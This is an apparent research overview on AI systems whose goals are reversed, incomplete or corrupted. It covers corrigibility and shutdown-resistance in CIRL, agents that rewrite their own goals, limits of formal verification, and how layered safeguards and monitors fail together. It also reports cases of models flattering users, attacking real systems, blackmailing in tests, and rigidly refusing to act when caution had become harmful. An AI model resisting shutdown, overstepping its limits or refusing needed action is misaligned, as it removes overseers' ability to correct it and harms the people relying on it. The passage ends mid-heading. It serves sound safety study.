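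$$U(x') + W(x') \ge U(x^*) + W(x^*), \quad \text{so} \quad U(x^*) - U(x') \le W(x') - W(x^*) \le 1.$$

If one unit is small on U's scale, the result is still good. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, because leaving boredom out of a goal changes its text only slightly but can raise the score of an endlessly repetitive future from nearly worthless to nearly perfect.

A commenter on the same post objected that a system may produce plenty of something it isn't trying to maximise, as the modern economy does with carbon dioxide. Some things that people value, perhaps including autonomy, may also be useful for achieving other goals, so a system could preserve them without being told to. That helps only with values that serve the system's other aims.

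Other critics focus on an assumption about who holds power. A wrong goal does the most damage if one system pursues it relentlessly and controls nearly everything. The same error does less damage if many people and systems share power, or if people can keep correcting the system. The future could then also turn out somewhere between superb and worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either superb or worthless, but rejects that focus because many actions besides reducing existential risk can also substantially affect the long-term future.

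The strongest of these replies is that the error could be corrected, but that helps only if the system accepts correction.

 

### Reversing the sign

Leaving out a value might produce a dull or empty future, but reversing the sign of the whole goal could produce something worse. If V scores outcomes by human values, a system that maximises −V works towards the outcome those values rank lowest. A system with an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might kill everyone for raw materials, but its goal would give it no reason to make anyone suffer. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term "suffering risks" for outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale. A reversed goal is one possible cause of such outcomes.

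The more accurately V captures human values, the worse its reversal, −V, becomes, because −V then specifies the worst outcome more precisely. This risk could therefore rise and then fall as alignment research advances, because it is close to zero if nobody tries to give a system human values and zero if the attempt succeeds perfectly.

Even a tiny chance of an error reversing a goal could matter. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the physically possible suffering. A goal of preventing suffering could remove at most that millionth, while the reversed goal could create nearly all the rest. Counting only suffering, the goal would do more expected harm than good if the chance of reversal were above about one in a million. The starting figure of a millionth is invented, and most people also care about things other than suffering.

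### Keeping designs away from the worst outcomes

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Yudkowsky proposes that designers keep an AI system far from any design that could produce a fate worse than death. A system that maximises a function V breaks this rule because flipping one sign would make it maximise −V. An extortionist could also use V to work out the most effective threat against the system.

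One obvious remedy is to add a decoy term W to the intended goal V, making some harmless event the worst thing possible, such as a particular string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. A system with a reversed sign would then cover the universe in these pieces of paper instead of torturing anyone. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, because a correctly working system would notice that the event was a danger only because its own goal mentioned it, and would therefore remove W from any successor it built. A decoy event that would sometimes happen anyway might avoid this problem. But W protects only against a reversal of the whole sum, V + W, and not against an error that reverses V alone and leaves the system maximising −V + W.

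A participant in a later forum discussion suggested multiplying instead. Let U run from 0 to 1, and let X be a trivial feature of the world that the system can set to 1 or −1. A system that maximises XU sets X to 1 and makes U as high as possible. If a bug makes it minimise XU, it sets X to −1 and still makes U as high as possible. This doesn't help if the sign error is inside the calculation of U and gives good outcomes low scores.

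Yudkowsky prefers never to give an early system a full description of human values, especially the parts that identify things worse than death. The system would instead do limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators had not approved. If it learned from labelled examples, people would give death and anything worse the same label. A reversed goal could still be deadly, but it would not direct the system towards anything worse than death.

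This advice is in tension with the argument from fragility, because *Value is Fragile* warns about systems with an incomplete description of human values. The two are compatible only if the system's tasks stay limited and people keep control of everything else.

### The debate over how likely a reversal is

OpenAI's account of the bug that reversed GPT-2's reward prompted a debate in online forums about whether the same could happen to a much more capable system. Sceptics argued that nearly everything else would have to go right for that to happen. The system would need an accurate description of human values, since reversing an inaccurate one would probably produce an arbitrary goal. It would also have to optimise well, and the error would have to get past reviews, tests and monitoring, even though a bug that makes a system do the opposite of its job would be among the easiest to notice.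 Many sign errors would also not reverse the whole goal. For example, reversing the value of trying new strategies might just leave a system stuck.

One sceptic estimated a chance of less than one in a million that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed. The sceptic found the bug more plausible in a system that was already capable when developers inserted a literal goal, but doubted that anyone would build such a system.

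The other side replied that a reversal had already happened at a leading AI company. One participant first put the chance of such a catastrophe at roughly 1 in 3,000. The sceptics' arguments lowered that estimate to about 1 in 30,000, which the participant still considered far too high for something so bad. Others worried more about errors after release. A programmer might change the meaning of a yes-or-no setting in a live database without updating every program that reads it, and a system that keeps learning from that database could begin working against its own target.

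The researchers noticed the GPT-2 error once training had finished, so the case does not show that such an error could persist in a powerful system. However, it has become less safe to assume, as the sceptics did, that a misaligned system would pass through a stage in which it was too unskilled to hide the problem. Pre-training now comes first, so a reversed reward would act on a model that already had many of its skills. The numerical estimates are guesses, made without data on comparable systems.

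### When a shutdown command is only evidence

If a goal is wrong, people will want to switch the system off. A system that maximises a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' corrections despite such incentives. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways to make a system corrigible: have it be indifferent to shutdown, act as if shutdown could never happen, or be uncertain about its goal.

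The approach based on uncertainty uses a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The system's task is to serve a person's goal, which it doesn't know and has to infer from what the person does. A command to stop is then evidence that continuing would be bad, so the system has a reason to obey without any special code for shutdown.

That reason depends on the system's prior, the probability it starts with. Suppose that an action is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and that stopping is worth 0. The person orders a stop with probability 0.1 if the action is good and 0.9 if it is bad. If the prior probability that the action is good is p, Bayes' rule gives the probability after one command:

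$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{stop}) = \frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p + 0.9\,(1-p)}$$

With a prior of 0.8, this is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. The expected value of continuing is 0.31 × 10 − 0.69 × 10, or about −3.8, so the system stops. Other priors give different results:

| Prior that the action is good | After one command | Expected value of continuing | Commands needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.31 | −3.8 | 1 |
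| 0.99 | 0.92 | +8.3 | 3 |
| 0.999999 | 0.99999 | +10.0 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | +10 | no number is enough |

Each command divides the odds that the action is good by nine if the system treats the commands as independent evidence. It might not, since a person who is mistaken once will probably repeat the mistake. If the prior is 1, the commands cannot lower the system's confidence that the action is good. A programmer who entered 1 instead of 0.8 would therefore disable the off switch without changing any code that mentions shutdown.

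### Carey's faulty systems

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how errors like this make the approach fail. The main example uses a sign error in the reward formula, and Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problems. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, the system's formula has a reversed sign, which turns the −50 into +54.

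A faulty system always takes the risky action, regardless of the recommendation, because its formula gives that action a value of at least 2 in either case. This loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever they advise. Letting the person recommend shutdown does not help, because the faulty system has no reason to follow that either.

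Earlier theorems showed that such a system does no harm on average when it departs from a person's instructions. Carey points out that the theorems assumed the system's beliefs about the person's goal were correct, an assumption the error makes false. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise draws the lesson that a system may still resist correction if designers specify its uncertainty badly.

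Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command works better. The person first recommends the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the system takes the risky route. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty system will, if it can, avoid the point at which the person could stop it.

Carey tried two ways of removing that incentive. The first was a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even a working system shut down, so it achieves nothing. The second was to give the system the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the system's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for instance because the system can reuse the button's parts.

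Checking the system's model of the person can fail too. One proposal has the system follow orders for a while, then act independently only if it could predict those orders accurately. Suppose a bug makes the system treat a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always perform the bad one. The system will appear to predict the person's orders perfectly and pass the check, but if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

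Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that people can verify by checking its code and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system but does not construct one. Any off switch needs something to work, but a small module needs much less to be right than an approach that relies on a correct prior and reward formula.

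A system with no faults can also fail to infer a person's goal from their actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that even a perfectly rational person's action cannot make the system certain of the true goal if that action is also the best choice under a rival goal. In the simplest case, where both goals have the same single best action, observing it tells the system nothing about which goal is the true one.

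### Agents that rewrite themselves

A sufficiently capable system might be able to change its own code, including its goal. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that such a system would normally protect its goal, because a future version with a different goal would be less likely to achieve the current one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached the same conclusion for a formal model of an agent.

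Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that the argument that agents will preserve their goals holds only if the agent anticipates how a modification will change its later behaviour and judges the future by its current goal. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its goal with one that always gives the top score. An agent that judges the future by whatever goal it will have then makes the change and stops caring about chess. An agent that ignores the effects of modification is indifferent to the change, and might damage itself by accident. An agent that meets both conditions leaves its goal alone, because the change would make it win fewer games.

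Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that preserves its goal will resist if its designers specified that goal wrongly and later want to correct it. A goal with its sign reversed by mistake would then be as stable as the correct goal.

Their proof also assumes that the agent always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens when the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best. In their model, each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent gives each step γ times the weight of the one before, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. So the most it can gain from any point onwards is 1/(1 − γ).

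Suppose that the agent's choices can cost up to ε in total, as judged at the first step. If it modifies itself in a way that loses δ from step t onwards, the loss counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the first step. That amount cannot exceed ε, so

$$\delta \le \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The possible loss grows exponentially with t until it reaches its maximum. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and ε of 0.01, an agent could work perfectly for 66 steps and then become a version that never does anything useful again. Discounted to the first step, that loss is less than 0.01.

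Errors in what the agent knows behave differently. If its goal misjudges each step by at most ε, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. Wrong beliefs about the world and excessive discounting of the future also cause losses that do not grow with time. The agent still optimises perfectly by its own slightly wrong standard, so it never chooses a successor that is worse by that standard. These are the limits for γ = 0.9, where the most the agent could gain is 10:

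| Where the 0.01 error lies | Loss at step 1 | Loss at step 51 | Loss from step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of actions | 0.01 | 1.94 | 10 |
| Goal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Beliefs about the world | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The 0.01 measures something different in each row, so the important comparison is across time. The figures are worst cases for an agent that can modify itself in any way at any moment while nobody corrects it. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this.

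The limit of 2ε/(1 − γ) on the agent's loss is useful only when an error changes the scores slightly. Once ε reaches 0.5, the limit equals everything the agent could gain, so it rules out no loss. A reversed sign can cause an error larger than that, because it can turn a score of 1 into 0.

Random errors in a goal can do harm comparable to that of the worst possible errors. Tětek and colleagues give an example in which the agent's average loss from random errors is at least a quarter of the worst-case loss. An optimiser is more vulnerable to random errors than a neural network's weights are, because it compares its options and tends to pick those that the errors make look better than they are.

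Self-modification might also leave a system unable to learn from correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how an agent that simplifies itself for a narrow task might discard the concepts of consent or deception because they don't improve its score. It would then treat people's corrections involving those concepts as noise. The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility, not something it has confirmed in deployed systems.

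### How trained values compare

Trained values have no single sign that an error could reverse. Even the activation pattern that OpenAI linked to morally questionable characters changes behaviour more by degree than by turning it on or off. But the reward used in training does have a sign, so this kind of error can affect a model while it trains.

Forgetting a value may also matter less with a language model, because the model reads about values such as boredom in many documents. A developer who writes a utility function has to include them explicitly. The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's training left a gap in only one part of its values, which looks more like the sum than the product. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, though, because he was concerned with systems powerful enough to shape the whole future, and a model can know what people value without acting on it.

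His advice on separation is hard to apply to language models. Developers who pre-train a model on an enormous collection of human writing can hardly keep it from learning what people consider worse than death. A model with a reversed goal could use that knowledge, even though the knowledge is not itself a goal.

Trained models also have no explicit calculation like the one in CIRL that makes them obey a stop command, so a programmer can't set a prior to 1 by mistake. But they can still explain evidence away, as Mythos 5 did when it kept deciding that its surroundings were simulated. A reviewer could find a prior of 1 in a CIRL system by reading one line of code, but couldn't find the equivalent in a trained model that way.

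## What does a specification guarantee when the system can fail?

Even a specification without errors controls a system only under certain conditions. Suppose a company writes a rule that its AI agent must never delete customers' files without permission. The rule protects customers only if it expresses what the company meant, training produced a model that follows it, and the model on the company's servers is still the one the company tested. The situations the agent encounters must also fit the rule's assumptions, such as that leaving a file alone does no harm.

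Different faults break different conditions:

| Condition | Faults that break it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The specification says what people meant | Missing or badly chosen goals | OpenAI rewarded thumbs-up ratings, and GPT-4o flattered its users |
| The system meets the specification | Training bugs, missing data | A reversed sign taught GPT-2 to write explicit text |
| The running system matches the one that developers checked | Compression, failing hardware, bugs in serving code | A compressed Llama model refused far fewer harmful requests |
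| The world fits the assumptions | Unexpected circumstances | Supposedly sealed tests had an internet connection |

If the four conditions fail with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_4$, then

$$P(\text{at least one fails}) \le p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4,$$

whether or not the failures are related. With 1% for each, the total risk is at most 4%. A perfect proof that the system meets its specification would remove one of the four terms, which still leaves a risk of up to 3%.

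### What a formal proof covers

Testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes this as a 100% guarantee, given specified assumptions.

The assumptions behind a proof can be wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several machines. All three had computer-checked proofs. The researchers read and tested the code for more than eight months and found 16 bugs. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications,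 and three were in the verification tools.

Many of the bugs came from false assumptions about the system's environment. One server relied on a single network read always delivering a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part arrived. Another was designed for a reliable network, so when a message arrived twice, old data could overwrite new data.

The specification of a system called IronFleet did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server did so anyway, but researchers removed that protection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included that property. The disagreement was about what the specification was meant to require, which no proof could settle.

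The most alarming bug was in the tool that ran IronFleet's proofs. The tool stopped reading the results after the first message, so it missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. When that happened, the tool reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because its package mixed 64-bit and 32-bit files.

Verification still seems to have worked well where it applied. Users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in one year in four unverified systems in real use. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals because the verified systems were small prototypes. The researchers also did not look for bugs in the operating system or the hardware, so there may have been more than 16 bugs.

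Proofs of this kind could secure much of the software around an AI model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that they could ensure an agent operates only within approved systems, and that AI coding agents may make such proofs practical on a large scale. The proofs would help with bugs in permission checks and sandboxes, but they would not necessarily have prevented Anthropic's hacking incidents, because a proof about a sandbox does not apply to a machine that somebody has set up differently.

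### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers have also verified neural networks, usually small ones that classify images. They typically try to prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an image cannot change the network's answer. If f(x) is the margin by which the right answer outscores its closest rival on image x, the claim about an original image x\* is

$$f(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x - x^* \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

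where ε sets how large a change the proof allows.

This is a claim about exact numbers, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot store 2²⁴ + 1, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. As a result, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many inputs the computer processes at once. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented an efficient way to find inputs that break the guarantees of two verification programs.

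Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* how large the gap can be. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The result depends on how the computer does its arithmetic, and the researchers used it to trigger wrong answers. One version scored 98.11% at 64-bit precision and 0.11% at 32-bit precision. Another was sensitive to the order of additions. On the same graphics processor with the same software, it scored 0.11% on images given one at a time and 98.11% on images given in batches of ten.

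The researchers then tried eight verification programs on these networks. All eight missed the precision switch and the hardest of the switches based on order, although the latter never activated in any of the environments tested. Ordinary networks have no such switches, and accidental rounding would rarely matter this much. But a proof about one way of running a network does not automatically cover another, and companies run the same language model on different chips and at different precisions. Mixed precision contributed to one of the 2025 bugs in Claude's serving code.

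A verification program could avoid the problem by using the same precision and order of operations as the real machine. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which works much like whole-number arithmetic and keeps rounding errors within known limits. Some forms of quantization could therefore make a network easier to verify, although quantization can also weaken refusal.

Size is another obstacle. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that a model with a few billion weights is already far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Refusal is also much harder to define than robustness, because nobody has a formula that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

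### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

One response is to check what an AI system proposes to do instead of proving that its weights are good. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a design with three parts besides the AI itself. A world model predicts the effects of the system's output. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the output meets the specification, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For a self-driving car, the specification might contain traffic rules and the world model might describe roads, weather and other drivers.

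This design would be valuable against selective loss. If a fault removed the AI's values but left its skill, the verifier would still reject a harmful plan, because it never relied on those values.

The guarantee then depends on everything except the AI. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the model matches the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the proposal, quotes a similar objection from another critic, Andrew Dickson. Engineers proved that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars had no internal bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer.

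Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. They suggest building hardware up from simple sensors, memory and processors, each with a proof based on physics and a way of revealing failure or tampering.

On errors in the world model, they reply that the guarantee can include the uncertainty. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps according to the model. The plan should then be safe in reality with probability at least

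$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With ε at 0.001, this is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. To keep it at 99% for a million steps, ε would have to be about one in 100 million. The calculation allows for error, but it needs a value for ε, which has to be estimated from evidence. That estimate is least reliable in situations nobody has seen before, where a guarantee would be most useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably only if its world is predictable enough to model. This shows at most that an accurate model is possible, not that people could write or understand one, and they accept that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity. They reply more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them where people can inspect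 them.

According to the later defence, a model can also be cautious instead of exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. The system would also compare predictions with events as it ran, and switch to a safer backup if they diverged. A commenter under the post called such monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", but monitoring is still useful when a guarantee is conditional, because people need to check that the condition holds.

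According to the same defence, the approach is well suited to power grids and supply chains but not to chatbots, because conversation is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Chatbots therefore depend mainly on rules in ordinary language.

### Rules that come with reasons

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. It also allows for the possibility that training has gone wrong. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize safety, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. The stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

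An instruction to respect oversight is sensible for a faulty system, but the fault may also affect whether the system follows it. Claude's respect for oversight depends on the same weights as its other values, so a training bug or careless compression could weaken both at once.

The Chain of Command in OpenAI's Model Spec helps if a user asks for something the operator has forbidden, but it helps less if a bug puts the wrong text in the system prompt, as happened with Grok, because that text appears to come from the operator.

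The case for explaining reasons is that examples of good behaviour fit more than one rule. If a model sees a thousand examples in which an assistant declines to delete files, it could learn "never delete files" or "protect what the user values". These rules lead to different actions only in unusual situations, such as when deleting one file would save all the others. The agents that ran to the right-hand end of a video game and ignored the coin had the same ambiguity in their training.

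Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on examples of good behaviour was often insufficient, that teaching the principles behind them could work better, and that doing both seemed to work best. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved Claude's behaviour even on tests that looked nothing like them. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* gives figures for a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone. Training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and training on the same responses with ethical reasoning added cut it to 3%.

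In a related method, researchers train a model on documents that discuss its specification before training it on examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that models trained this way kept to their values significantly better, including in situations their training had not covered. The research came from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

These results come from intact models in new situations, so they don't show whether values survive damage. In Turner and colleagues' experiment with bad medical advice, general misbehaviour withstood disturbance better than narrow misbehaviour. If good values behave the same way, a broad principle might survive noise better than a list of narrow rules, but this is a guess.

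### When following the rule does harm

A model can also fail by following a good rule after circumstances have changed. Suppose an agent notices a program writing heavily to a company's disk when a routine archiving job is scheduled. The cautious choice is to record the activity and wait for a person. Then a monitor shows that the program is encrypting files and has changed more than 4,000 of them in 90 seconds. Waiting is now dangerous, and the agent should stop the program immediately.

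Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested 12 models on pairs of cases like this. Both cases in a pair offered the same actions, but one included an update that made the normally safe action harmful. For the pairs where a model chose correctly without the update, they measured how often it chose the same action with the update, and called this the brittleness rate.

The average rate was 32.4% on 351 safety dilemmas and 15.1% on everyday commonsense questions with similar updates, a gap of 17.4 points before rounding. Every model had a higher rate on the safety dilemmas, although the gap for Qwen3-32B was less than one point. General difficulty with updates therefore cannot explain the whole result.

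Ordinary accuracy did not predict brittleness. In dilemmas about how to share a limited resource, all 12 models scored above 90% without the update, yet their brittleness rates ranged from 13.7% to 90.0%:

| Model | Correct without the update | Brittleness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 93.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 51.3% |
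| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 90.0% |

A developer who tested only the ordinary cases would have ranked Llama-3.1-8B above the other four.

The models had usually understood the change. Choi and Kwon examined 121 written explanations of failures from 11 models. Ten of the models mentioned the update every time, while Llama-3.1-8B mentioned it in only 59% of its failures. In 76% of all the failures, the model said it would refuse that kind of action in any situation. The models were apparently following the rule without regard to its purpose. Mythos 5 made almost the opposite mistake when it attacked real systems, because it was reckless rather than too cautious, but it too could state the crucial fact without acting on it.

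Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed the update as fabricated or manipulative in 67% of its failures, compared with 3% for the other models, excluding Llama-3.1-8B. Some suspicion is reasonable, since attackers do hide false claims in text that models read. Choi and Kwon think Claude is too suspicious, partly because it never showed this distrust on the commonsense questions. They also warn that a model trained to accept updates more readily might become easier to manipulate. They did not vary how the models were trained, so the study cannot show whether learning reasons makes a model less brittle.

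### What extra layers buy

Because any one safeguard can fail, developers use several. A harmful request might have to get past the model's refusal, a filter on its output and a permission check. If each fails once in 100 cases and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million cases.

Now suppose that in one case out of 1,000, some shared cause disables all of them. If c is the probability of the shared cause, q is the probability that each safeguard fails for its own reasons, and n is the number of safeguards, then

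$$P(\text{all fail}) = c + (1-c)\,q^n.$$

| Safeguards | Independent failures only | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With the shared cause, three safeguards are about a thousand times less reliable than the simple calculation suggests, and a fourth adds almost no protection. Engineers call this common-cause failure. In an AI product, the shared cause could be a faulty server, a false statement that both the model and its monitor read, or a flaw in the base model they share.

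Choi and Kwon, for example, wrote 24 scenarios in which caution becomes harmful, including the one with the encrypted files. They tested three safeguards that check only the agent's action: a search for dangerous patterns in commands, a safety classifier, and a language model applying a fixed policy. The safeguards caught between three and six of six openly destructive actions, but all three missed all 24 harmful omissions, because "record it and wait" looks harmless without information about the system's state. A judge that also received this information caught all 24, but this is a best case because the judge had the same information as the agent.

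### Programs that fail together

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions would fail independently. Several versions would run side by side and vote, so a mistake in one should not matter. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a million more.

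The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Individual pairs are more striking still. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been

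$$\frac{323 \times 936}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.3.$$

In fact, program 20 failed on every one of the 323 tests that program 8 failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They caution that they studied one small program, and that several versions may still be better than one, though by less than theory predicts.

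N-version programming has become attractive again because language models write code cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started generating many versions of a program from one specification. If a single model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did. Voting also cannot correct an error in the specification, since every version will reproduce it.

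### A simple controller in reserve

Another approach is to back up a complex controller with a much simpler one. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a "black-box simplex" design, in which an advanced controller runs the system as long as a basic controller could still bring it back to safety. The software keeps predicting the next couple of steps, and the basic controller takes over before they can put the system beyond recovery.

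Engineers then have to prove that the basic controller and the switch work, but not that the advanced controller does. The advanced controller could be a large neural network with damaged weights or the wrong aims, because the switch responds only to where the controller is taking the system. Carey's small shutdown module relies on the same principle. The protection fails if both controllers depend on the same faulty sensor or processor.

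The design also needs a safe state to return to. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed, which works because a stopped train is usually safe. An AI agent may have no such state. If the agent is guarding a server while a malicious program encrypts the files, a backup that stops it will let the damage continue.

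## How can a fault that changes values be detected and contained?

A backup controller or a human operator can step in only after something shows that the main system has gone wrong. The classic way to find an error in a computation is to run it twice and compare the results. ByteDance found defective GPUs by repeating training steps whose results should have matched to the last bit. This check is harder to apply to a chatbot, because even one with no fault can answer the same question differently each time.

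### Why two correct runs can differ

Setting a chatbot's sampling temperature to zero removes the randomness in how it picks tokens, because the software always takes the most probable one. Its replies still vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City.

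The variation starts with rounding, which makes a total depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines got 102 different totals by adding the same eight numbers in different orders. The order varies mainly because of batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The fastest way to divide up the additions depends on how many requests there are, so a user's reply depends slightly on how busy the server is. Engineers often blame the unpredictable order in which a GPU's many cores finish, but a GPU that multiplies the same numbers 1,000 times gives identical results. The tiny differences caused by batching can decide between two tokens with almost equal probabilities, and a borderline refusal could presumably change in the same way on a healthy server.

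Thinking Machines wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies then matched. The new routines were slower, though the company had made little effort to speed them up. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the new routines, or 42 after one improvement.

With such routines, an operator could resend a fixed set of requests every hour and treat any difference from the expected replies as a sign that the weights, prompt, code or hardware had changed. The expected replies would hold for only one kind of chip and one version of the software, so Claude, which runs on three kinds of chip, would need at least three sets. Every intended update would also change the expected replies. A mismatch would not show whether the model's values had changed.

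### Counting harmful responses

When exact comparison is impossible, testers can compare rates instead. If the old version of a model gives harmful responses at a rate p₁ and the new one at a rate p₂, the number of responses they need from each version is roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The rarer the harmful responses, the more testing it takes to notice that they have doubled:

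| Harmful-response rate | Responses needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 10% rising to 20% | about 200 |
| 1% rising to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% rising to 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% rising to 0.02% | about 235,000 |

A few dozen requests would be enough to detect a loss as large as the 68-point fall in refusal that Kadadekar measured. Detecting small changes in rare behaviour takes many more, especially when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge flags every harmful response but also 1% of harmless ones, a rise in harmful responses from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the share flagged from about 1.1% to 1.2%. Detecting that increase takes about 182,000 responses from each version of the model.

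Running the test daily with a 5% false-alarm rate gives about 18 false alarms a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% cuts that to about one every three years, but the test then needs about 51,000 responses from each version.

A perfect score also proves less than it seems to. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful responses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

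$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the ones the model will meet, so it does not cover dormant faults like the one triggered by a marker in Betley and colleagues' experiment.

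### What ordinary evaluations missed

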